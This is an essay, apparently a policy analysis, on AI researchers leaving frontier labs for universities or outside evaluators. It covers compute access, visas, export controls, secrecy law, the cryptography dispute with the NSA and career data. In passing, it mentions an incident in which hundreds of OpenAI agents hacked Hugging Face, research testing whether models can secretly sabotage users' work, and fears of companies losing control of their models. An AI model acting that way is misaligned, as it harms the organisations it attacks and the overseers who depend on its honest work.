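In July 2026 Nvidia gave LawZero an undisclosed amount of computing time, which LawZero called essential for training and testing parts of Scientist AI at scale. Marin relied on similar gifts. In 2025 Nvidia and the National Science Foundation together committed $152 million to the Allen Institute for AI. Such gifts can be much larger than a public allocation, and they often come with technical help.

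A company can pause its donated compute, as three of NAIRR's cloud providers did. A group may also have to adapt its software to the donor's chips. Most AI code runs first on Nvidia GPUs, so moving it to Google's TPUs or AMD's chips takes time, and moving it back takes more time. Public machines can cause the same problem. British researchers who had adapted their programs to Dawn's Intel GPUs now find AMD chips at Cambridge. AMD (2026) has promised to invest up to £2 billion in the UK over five years.

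The donor, Nvidia, may also have an interest in the results because it sells chips to the companies whose agents Scientist AI is supposed to check. There is no public evidence that Nvidia has tried to influence LawZero, but a group that needs another donation next year has a reason to avoid offending the donor.

### Leaving the United States for a foreign post

A researcher who moves abroad generally loses access to NAIRR, which requires a US-based institution. AIRR requires project leaders to have a contract with an eligible organisation that lasts longer than the project, and the work must take place in the UK. They therefore need a job offer before they can apply for computing time. Canada plans a public AI supercomputer, but it won't be ready soon. The government was accepting bids to build it until June 2026, with up to $890 million available, according to the law firm Torys (2026).

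Someone on an H-1B, the usual US visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. A foreign post may be simpler for them than an American one. The UK's Global Talent visa does not tie a researcher to one employer, although AIRR would still require a contract. Switzerland limits how many people from outside Europe it admits for work each year.

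US export rules could limit the supply of chips for foreign machines. Empire AI, AIRR, Alps and JUPITER all run on chips from American companies, and the US government controls where those companies can sell their most advanced products. A rule issued in January 2025 would have let the UK, Canada and Germany buy freely but limited sales to Switzerland, where Alps is located. The Trump administration dropped it that May, before companies had to comply. A future rule could stop the Swiss centre from replacing its GPUs, though it could not shut down the ones already installed. Researchers who move abroad may also lose access to American machines, since Empire AI bans remote access from countries on a restricted list.

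Setting up a group takes longer than getting the first GPU-hours. A researcher might need several months to find a post and get a visa, and then another month waiting for a Gateway award. Doctoral students usually start in the autumn and need time to learn the methods, so the first large experiment could easily come a year or more after the researcher left the lab. Someone who joins an established group, or an institute that already has chips and engineers, could avoid much of that delay.

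## Whether university research could stay open if frontier AI became secret

Besides a post and enough chips, an academic researcher needs the freedom to publish. Under current US law, the government generally can't classify research that it neither paid for nor controls, so most of what a professor does with campus GPUs and open-weight models would stay legal. But even without banning publication, the government could cut off grants, new chips and access to American companies' models.

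### Why nuclear research is different

Information is ordinarily classified only when an official decides to classify it. Under President Obama's 2009 Executive Order 13526, officials may do this only if the government owns or controls the information, or if it was produced by or for the government. The order also bars them from classifying basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security. A frontier lab's work under a government contract could qualify for classification, but the order would not cover a professor who independently found the same training method using the university's money.

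The Atomic Energy Act makes some nuclear information secret without anyone deciding to classify it. This category, called Restricted Data, covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to generate energy. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is secret until the government declassifies it, no matter who came up with it. Congress adopted the rule in 1946 because a single publication might reveal how to make a weapon before any official had read it.

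Courts have barely tested the rule on private citizens. In 1979 the government sued *The Progressive*, a magazine, to stop it from publishing an article by Howard Morland, a journalist without a security clearance, on how hydrogen bombs work. A federal judge blocked publication for several months. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether Congress can make a citizen's own ideas secret.

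No publicly known law does the same for AI. A model's answer could count as Restricted Data if it described a nuclear bomb, but training methods, weights and safety tests do not. Congress could pass such a law, but it would be hard to write because companies train translation systems with the same methods as frontier models. It is unclear whether courts would uphold it.

### What the government can restrict on campus

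| Instrument | What the government can restrict with it | What stays outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Sharing controlled technology with foreigners, even inside the United States | Results of fundamental research that the researcher intends to publish |
| Invention Secrecy Act | Inventions described in a patent application | Inventions nobody tries to patent |
| Grant conditions | Work the grant pays for | Work with other funding |
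| Defense Production Act | The order in which American suppliers fill orders | Publication |

The broadest protection for universities is National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), a presidential policy from 1985. Its text, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, as distinct from proprietary research and industrial development. Federally funded fundamental research should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", according to the White House announcement (Reagan Library, 1985). An agency that thinks a project needs secrecy is supposed to classify it, preferably before awarding the money.

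The directive has an exception for restrictions in US statutes. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, a 1986 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, called this a loophole. It also noted that the memorandum sent to Cabinet officers with the directive did not mention preserving openness. Still, COGR, an association of research universities, noted in 2001 that nobody had revoked the policy, and the Defense Department endorsed it again in a 2010 memo reproduced in AAU's *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*. But because it is only a policy, a president could withdraw it without asking Congress.

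**Export controls** matter on campus because the Commerce Department treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's country. Its regulations exclude technology from fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish it and have accepted no secrecy restrictions. A professor can therefore teach a Chinese doctoral student about an optimiser that the group plans to publish. The exclusion does not cover equipment, or confidential technology that a company has lent to the group, so COGR's summary overstates it by describing university research as simply "excluded from export controls".

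The department could also narrow the exclusion by changing its own regulations. The abandoned export rule of January 2025 shows what such a change might look like for AI. It would have controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP but exempted published weights. The 100 H100s in the earlier example, running for 30 days, provide only a thousandth of that compute, so a similar rule would not affect most university training unless the government set the threshold far lower.

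The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the patent office order an applicant not to disclose an invention, even one the government didn't fund, if a defence agency thinks disclosure would harm national security. An order lasts a year and the office can renew it, and anyone who breaks it risks up to two years in prison. Researchers can mostly avoid the act by publishing first. They can still apply for a US patent within a year of publication, though they usually lose the right to one in other countries. A university that insists on patenting a method before publication risks a secrecy order, which its researcher may not want.

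Federal grants can carry conditions that the government could not impose on everyone. If a university agrees to let an agency approve papers before publication, it also loses the export exclusion for that project. The government's power to set such conditions is limited. In 1991 a federal judge ruled for Stanford against the National Institutes of Health, which had wanted control over the release of preliminary findings from artificial-heart research. But that was one trial court's decision, and an agency can usually avoid the argument by not funding the work. The government can also withhold NAIRR allocations, since it decides what the programme supports.

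The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government require suppliers to fill its priority orders before their ordinary ones and to pass the priority on to their own American suppliers. If a classified project needed 100,000 GPUs, Nvidia might have to deliver them before a university's 400. A two-year delay could set the university back as much as the long gap between purchases did at the Kempner Institute, even though its researchers could still legally publish. The act also covers services, so the government could claim cloud capacity. The power to requisition property under the act lapsed in the 1950s, so taking GPUs already installed on a campus would probably need another legal basis. Congress has to renew most of the act periodically.

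### Universities that refuse classified work

Many leading universities ban classified research on campus. Stanford ended it after student protests in 1969. MIT does its classified work at Lincoln Laboratory, about 15 miles from the main campus, and Harvard does not accept any. These universities want students and foreign staff to be able to take part in research, and they want to judge doctoral theses and candidates for professorships on published work. Many also refuse contracts that limit publication, partly to keep their research exempt from export controls.

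A researcher who has refused a clearance would be comfortable at a university that bans classified research on campus, since no campus project could require one. But a ban cannot keep a subject open. If an agency classified a grant-funded project, the university would have to give it up or move it to a separate laboratory where the researcher could not follow. Professors would also need a clearance to test a classified model, and they would have to do it off campus.

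### How academic cryptography stayed open

The nearest precedent is the dispute between the NSA and university cryptographers that began in the 1970s. The agency then had a near-monopoly on advanced cryptography in the United States. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first agreeing on a secret key. The next year three researchers at MIT found a practical version, RSA, which became one of the main ways of protecting internet traffic.

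In July 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private individual, warned the engineers' association IEEE that publishing cryptography research might violate arms export law. Hellman consulted Stanford's lawyer, who found that neither the executive order on classification nor the Atomic Energy Act prevented publishing unclassified cryptography. The only remaining obstacle was the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, which would apply only if giving a talk could count as exporting weapons. Hellman spoke at a conference that October as planned. On the lawyer's advice he also presented two students' papers, because a long court case would have damaged their careers more than his.

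The following year, Justice Department lawyers advised that using the arms export rules to stop private scientists from disclosing cryptographic ideas would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The advice did not end the practice everywhere. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes officials applying the export rules on technical data to academic research presented at open scientific meetings in the United States, on the grounds that foreigners might hear it.

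The government briefly had more success with patents. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977. Six months later, according to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), the patent office sent him a secrecy order under the 1951 act. He could be prosecuted if he explained his invention to anyone but federal agents. His university's chancellor protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order within about two months.

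The next fight, over funding, began in August 1980, when the National Science Foundation told Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of RSA, that it would not pay for part of his research because the NSA wanted to fund it instead. Adleman objected because he did not know what conditions would come with the agency's money. Landau, a mathematician, recalls in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* that the story reached the front page of *The New York Times*. The foundation eventually funded the work itself. Landau compared the episode with physicists' loss of freedom at Los Alamos and the 1976 rules on genetic engineering, and wrote that mathematicians had until then been free from such restraint.

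Officials were unsure what controls on cryptography the law allowed. The House Committee on Government Operations (1980) investigated cryptography together with patent secrecy and nuclear data. A 1981 study by NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, listed among the open disputes whether any statute authorised such controls and whether the Constitution prohibited them.

The two sides settled on a voluntary system. At the NSA's request, the American Council on Education, an association of colleges, had assembled a group of academics and the agency's chief lawyer. The group considered but rejected a law that would have made review compulsory. *Report of the Public Cryptography Study Group* (Denning, 1981) set out its proposal. Authors would send papers to the NSA before publication, and the agency would explain any changes it wanted. If an author disagreed, a committee of five could advise, two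 chosen by the NSA and three by the president's science adviser. Authors would remain free to publish whatever they liked. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought even voluntary restraint would damage the field.

Some researchers sent in their papers, but the system never became law and faded as the field grew. In 1989 the NSA objected to a paper on encryption software by Ralph Merkle, a Xerox researcher who had been one of the students Hellman spoke for in 1977. An outside reader posted the paper on the internet, and the agency took no action against him.

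The government then turned from papers to products. In April 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted telephone calls while government agencies held spare keys. According to the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 1994), the White House presented the plan as voluntary. Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T, found a serious flaw, and the administration eventually abandoned the plan. It also loosened the export rules, and in 2000 it largely exempted published encryption code from licensing. By then several federal courts had ruled that source code is a form of speech, though the Supreme Court has never decided the question.

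The cryptographers won partly because the law was on their side, but also because their universities backed them, the press was interested, and banks and software companies needed strong encryption. The dispute also led to the 1982 National Academies study, which recommended leaving most university research unrestricted and prepared the way for NSDD-189.

### The NSA's requests to AI companies in 2026

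The same agency has now returned to the subject. VandeHei reports that the matter had been developing since the summer of 2026, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. Officials feared that China might steal the work and asked the companies to pause. Geo News dates Anthropic's pause to October and Google's standstill to November.

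The NSA is also considering rules that would give it a first look at important findings and limit commercial users' ability to find weaknesses with AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide how such research is done.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that researchers at each company had used unreleased models to find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had reported them to the government (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses did not affect the new standards designed to resist quantum computers. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They did not mention a pause, and they endorsed the view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The pause, whatever it covered, did not prevent Anthropic from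 publishing separate results on 30 November on lattice cryptography, the basis of several of the new standards.

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, accepts that researchers should be careful about when and how they reveal a weakness in a system people use (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). But she argues that this is different from slowing the research, because people come to trust encryption when it survives open attempts to break it. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the subject, having co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but cryptographers without such an interest have made the same argument for decades. Daniel Castro, in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (2026), adds the example of the Clipper chip, in which outsiders found a flaw that the government had missed.

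The reported requests went to companies, and there is no public evidence that the NSA has ordered any university to stop research. Reuters could not establish how widely the agency plans to apply its rules. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) reported that the restrictions would also cut academics off from AI tools for encryption research, and that the NSA's legal authority was unclear. The loss of access is plausible because professors use the same commercial models as everyone else, and the joint statement already promised stronger safeguards on those models. A university cryptographer could lose the best tools but still be legally free to publish. Open-weight models would still work, but they are months behind the best commercial models.

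### Whether AI would be easier to close off

People who expect open AI research to survive can cite the history of cryptography as well as the law. British government mathematicians invented public-key cryptography in secret, and academics at Stanford and MIT invented it again several years later, before the British work became public in 1997. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, makes a similar point about the NSA's plans: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." If university groups keep finding methods like FlashAttention and DPO with a handful of GPUs, a classified project could hide how it uses such methods but could not stop others from inventing them.

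Nuclear physics is a less encouraging precedent. In 1940, before any law required it, American physicists agreed to hold back papers on uranium fission. The government later controlled the uranium, the reactors and most of the people who knew how to use them. Physicists elsewhere could still reason about fission, and a Soviet physicist guessed from the missing papers that the Americans were working on a bomb. But nobody at an ordinary university could have built or tested one.

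Martin Hellman needed little more than paper and a modest computer for his cryptography research, and anyone could check the result. An AI researcher needs chips, which come from a few suppliers, and often a model that belongs to a company. The government's June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cut off access to those models within a day, whereas the dispute over academic cryptography lasted for decades.

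Goldwasser's argument also applies better to some AI research than to the rest. A published attack on a chatbot resembles a published attack on a cipher, because the developer can fix the weakness once it is reported. Once a more efficient training method is published, no similar fix can stop others from using it. If officials believed that the method would help China, they would have a stronger case for secrecy, so researchers who invent such methods should expect more pressure than those who test models. At present, that pressure would probably be a request, as it was in cryptography, and the researcher could refuse. A compulsory system for privately funded AI research would almost certainly need a new law and would face a First Amendment challenge whose outcome nobody can predict.

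Researchers who refuse to join a classified project also keep publication rights that those who join give up. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled against Frank Snepp, a former Central Intelligence Agency officer who had published a book without the review his contract required. He lost all his earnings from it, even though the government did not claim that the book contained classified information. A researcher who left a classified AI project for a university would probably have signed a similar agreement, and might need approval for papers on related work for the rest of their career. One who had refused to join would mainly have to protect a former employer's trade secrets.

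## What happened to researchers who moved

Most evidence on AI careers concerns people who left universities for companies, where they usually earn much more and publish much less. Evidence on the opposite move comes mainly from individual cases. A few are encouraging, because frontier labs adopted work the researchers did after moving to universities.

### From universities to companies

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) tracks the employers, earnings and publications of 42,000 AI researchers by linking published papers to US Census employment records from 2001 to 2021. Most earlier studies inferred careers from the affiliations printed on papers, so people who joined a company and stopped publishing disappeared from the data.

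Industry employed 48% of these researchers in 2001 and 68% in 2019. "Industry" here means any employer outside higher education, including hospitals and nonprofits. The share of academics who left for industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% during the 2010s and early 2020s. By 2021, researchers under 40 were leaving at six times the rate of older ones. The most successful young academics seem especially likely to leave. Schneier on Security cites a 2025 model in which highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry within a year than ten-year veterans with average citations.

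Pay is an obvious reason. In 2015 dollars, the top 1% of industry researchers earned about $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, while the top 1% of academics earned $301,000 and $392,000. The gap grew fivefold, to about $1.5 million, and the industry figure leaves out stock options that employees had not yet exercised. A researcher who moved from the top of industry to the top of academia would take a pay cut of about 80%. Some lab employees own enough shares to accept that, but a junior researcher with a mortgage may not.

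About 70% of the academics who moved to industry were still there five years later. Akcigit and colleagues do not say what happened to the others. Some returned to universities, and others may have retired, moved abroad or become self-employed, which would remove them from the records. So at most about 30% had returned to universities by then, and the true share could be much lower.

There is less information about people leaving frontier labs. Fortune (2026) reported figures from Zeki, a company that tracks technical talent, on researchers and advanced engineers who left Google DeepMind over 12 months. Anthropic hired 25% of them, Meta 21% and OpenAI 14%. Universities, start-ups and all other employers hired the remaining 40%. If a classified project absorbed the leading labs, someone who refused to join it could not move to the three most popular destinations, so a larger share of people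 might choose universities.

### What they published afterwards

To measure how a move affects research, Akcigit and colleagues compared academics who went to industry between 2004 and 2018 with academics who changed universities. They matched the two groups by age, field and year. Both groups had been willing to change jobs, which makes the comparison fairer than one with academics who stayed put.

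Three years after moving to industry, researchers were publishing roughly 65% fewer papers than they otherwise would have (an estimated effect of −1.04 on a natural log scale). They had averaged 2.1 papers a year before moving, so a fall of that size would leave about 0.7. Their patents rose by 530%, but only from 0.06 a year to about 0.4.

*The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) found a similar pattern in different data. The study matched computer science conference papers to their authors' online career profiles, covering about 150,000 people worldwide. It compared researchers who moved to Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta or Microsoft with researchers who took tenure-track university posts. Five years later, those at the companies were publishing 57% fewer papers relative to the new professors, and 46% fewer in AI.

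Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that these moves reduce the number of published AI papers by about 1,050 a year. They warn that this estimate is too high if researchers temporarily published more to get hired.

The effect on quality is less clear. In the same data, researchers who joined the six companies became more likely to write an AI paper among the most-cited tenth. Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2025), in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, found that researchers' work tended to become less novel and less influential after they moved to industry. Both findings could be right, because a company may publish a few highly cited papers while the average paper by its staff gets less attention than their earlier academic work.

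None of these measures covers the researchers' unpublished work. Someone who stopped publishing after joining Google may have spent the time improving Gemini. The fall in papers is good evidence that the public learns less from researchers after they join companies, but it does not show that the researchers accomplish less.

### Why the opposite move could turn out differently

These studies cannot show that leaving a company would almost triple a researcher's papers, even if joining one cuts them by 65%. Akcigit and colleagues included people in their output comparison only if they stayed outside academia for four years after moving, which excludes anyone who returned sooner. Miserocchi and colleagues studied each person's first move to a top company or a tenure-track post, so their results do not describe later returns either.

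A researcher who moves to a company may publish less just because the company keeps results secret. One who returns to a university regains the freedom to publish but loses access to the company's chips, data and engineers, and has to teach and apply for grants.

People who return probably also differ from those who left. Miserocchi and colleagues studied first-time submitters to ICLR, a leading AI conference that publishes its reviews. Two to three years later, those with accepted papers were about 4.5 to 6.7 percentage points more likely to have moved to one of the six companies than comparable authors with rejected ones. Companies therefore hire people partly for recent success. Researchers leave companies for many reasons, including disagreement, boredom, family and losing their jobs, and their later output would partly reflect those reasons.

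The data are also old. The Census records end in 2021, before ChatGPT, and the other study's six companies do not include OpenAI or Anthropic. A researcher who returned to campus in 2015 lost far less compute than one returning today would.

A better study would compare people moving from companies to universities with people moving between companies. Census records could support that comparison for the years they cover, but someone would still have to find out whether frontier labs used the work of those who returned to universities.

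In 2017–2021, 11.5% of academic AI researchers also held a job outside academia, up from 9.9% in the earlier years, and these figures leave out most consulting. A part-time job at a lab can provide access to its models and chips. Someone who had refused a security clearance could not expect a similar arrangement with a classified project.

### Professors joining labs in 2026

Far more well-known academics were joining AI companies in 2026 than leaving them. *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, cites The Atlantic's rough count of at least 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies. By comparison, the Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two* cites a study that found 211 AI professors left North American universities between 2004 and 2018, 149 for industry jobs and 62 to found start-ups.

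According to 张, The Information listed several professors who had moved that year. Bo Li of the University of Illinois and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford joined Meta in July. Maissam Barkeshli, a physicist, joined Anthropic, and Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California went to Google DeepMind on sabbatical in March.

AI labs are also hiring academics from other fields. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) reported that Jacob Tsimerman, a University of Toronto mathematician, won the Fields Medal in July and announced minutes later that he was joining OpenAI's safety division. Google and Anthropic had hired three leading economics professors since May. In September, with two of her professors away for the year, the dean of Stanford's business school said she worried about losing faculty to the labs (*Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI*,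 The News International, 2026).

Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor and accomplished safety researcher, joined Google DeepMind because she wanted the data, compute and budget that frontier safety research required. Many safety experiments fit on a campus cluster, but she decided that hers needed more, which is some evidence against the idea that safety researchers can work anywhere.

Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told The Information that professors should be able to spend time in industry and bring what they learn back to their students. He expects most colleagues now on leave at AI labs to stay there. He said that after using a company's resources, he would find it very hard to return to a university and work with graduate students who had very little equipment.

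Gonzalez was predicting what people still on leave would do. The prediction is plausible, since 70% of academics who moved to industry were still there after five years, but many of those who stayed had probably resigned their university posts. Professors on leave still have a job waiting, so they might return more often.

This wave of departures has advantages for someone leaving a lab, because universities that have lost AI professors need people to teach the subject, and a former lab researcher would know things that few remaining faculty do. But a department may be unable to fill a post while its holder is on leave. Recruiting students could also be harder, since the share of new AI PhDs who took academic jobs fell from 41.6% in 2011 to 20% in 2022, according to Stanford figures cited by 爱范儿.

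Some academics have turned down the AI labs. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warns that society could lose the expertise to govern AI as the labs draw professors and students away from universities.

### Researchers who went back to universities

Pieter Abbeel, a robotics professor at Berkeley, is the clearest case of a researcher whose work after leaving a lab was adopted by labs. He worked at OpenAI in 2016 and 2017, then divided his time between the university and a robotics company he co-founded. In 2020 he and two doctoral students, Jonathan Ho and Ajay Jain, published a better way to train diffusion models, which create images by removing noise step by step. They ran their experiments on donated Google hardware roughly equivalent to eight GPUs. OpenAI published refinements to the method the following year, and both OpenAI and Google, which Ho joined, went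 on to build their image generators on diffusion.

Jacob Steinhardt also worked at OpenAI before becoming a professor at Berkeley in 2019. The next year, he and several colleagues released MMLU, a test with about 16,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reported their new models' scores on it for several years, until most leading models' scores were too high to distinguish them. Writing the questions took a lot of work but almost no compute. Steinhardt later co-founded Transluce, a nonprofit that develops tools for examining AI systems.

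Fei-Fei Li took leave from Stanford to lead AI at Google Cloud and returned in 2018. She co-founded Stanford HAI, the institute that publishes the AI Index, campaigned for a national research cloud, and then served on the task force that planned NAIRR. Her return may have helped other academics get compute, an effect that wouldn't show up in her own papers. In 2024 she founded an AI company, World Labs.

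Two more recent returns are harder to assess. David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto led a team at Anthropic that tested models for dangerous behaviour, and helped develop tests of whether a model could secretly sabotage its users' work. Back in Toronto, he co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which argues that people could slowly lose influence over society as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government. Governments and labs might take that argument seriously without changing any particular model, so the paper's effect would be hard to trace.

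Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, spent two years at OpenAI, starting in 2022. He designed a way to hide a statistical signal in a model's text so that software could recognise the text as AI-written. OpenAI built a prototype but still had not released it in August 2024, when The Wall Street Journal reported on the company's internal debate about it. Aaronson is best known for his work on quantum computing, so he could return to a career that did not depend on access to frontier models.

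These cases show that someone can leave a frontier lab and still do work that matters to it, but not how often this happens, because prominent people are not representative of everyone who leaves. Someone who returned to a university and published little of note would be unlikely to be included here. Abbeel, Li, Duvenaud and Aaronson were already established professors when they joined a company, with universities to return to. A younger researcher who went straight from a doctorate to a lab would first have to compete for an academic post, possibly with few recent publications.

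The two clearest successes also date from 2020, when frontier models were much smaller and labs published more about how they built them. But eight chips were enough to show that diffusion models were promising, and later to show the same for FlashAttention and DPO, so this kind of success is still possible.

### Leaving for an outside evaluator

Some researchers who leave labs join organisations that specialise in testing models. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August 2026 and announced two weeks later that he would join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he argues that political support for slowing AI is unlikely while nobody outside the companies can see how advanced their systems are, and that a company could lose control of its models without the public knowing. He wants to show that independent checks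 are possible, and calls for companies to report more safety incidents and submit to outside assessments.

Benton's choice fits the work he wants to do. In August METR had published an investigation of an incident in which hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and its inside assessment of Anthropic's research followed that autumn. A professor would find it hard to get that kind of access. Benton had not yet started at METR when he wrote, so his departure is better evidence of where a safety researcher expects to be useful than of what he achieved there.

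Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in early September prompted Benton to explain his own decision sooner than he had planned. Coxon told Time that there was an "atmosphere of almost resignation" among those who stayed. He said they accepted that the race to build more powerful AI was happening and focused on making their own work as safe as possible, even if they thought the whole effort might spiral out of control. His resignation is evidence that people do leave over such concerns, but it does not show whether they can continue their research afterwards.

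### Bengio's appeal and the case for staying

On 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, who founded LawZero, published an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He was trying to persuade more people to leave, and addressed researchers he had trained and others who had learned from his work. He admitted that he had spent years playing down the risks of AI because he did not want to believe his own research could do harm.

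Bengio argues that the companies' safety work does too little to slow a dangerous race, and that it sometimes conflicts with making the next model easier to release. He rejects the claim that one company or country must get ahead because its rivals would be less responsible, since he thinks none of them is prepared to build advanced AI safely. He also doubts that governments will regulate in time.

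He concedes that there are real reasons to stay, above all that employees have "vastly more information and resources" than the public to do good with. This concession matters because many of the safety problems Bengio worries about may first appear in systems that only employees can examine.

Bengio's letter is also partly a recruitment appeal. He offers LawZero as an example of a better path and says it and similar groups need people. Someone who accepted his moral argument would still have to decide which outside job suited their research.

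Benton describes the main argument for staying, as he heard it from safety researchers at AI companies. They feel trapped because less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, but they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. Evan Hubinger, Benton's former manager at Anthropic, thinks there is a greater than 10% chance that AI kills everyone. People can therefore take the danger very seriously and still choose to work at a lab.

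This argument's strength depends on who would replace the person leaving. If a lab can quickly hire someone equally skilled and careful, the departure does little harm to its safety work, and the researcher may contribute more at a university or evaluator that has few such people. If the replacement would be much less careful, leaving could make the lab's models more dangerous. The argument also assumes that a careful employee can change what the company does. A researcher who can delay a release has more reason to stay than one whose warnings are routinely ignored by managers.

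A classified project would make replacements harder to find, because it could hire only people willing and able to get a clearance. Each safety researcher who refused would then leave a larger gap in the project.
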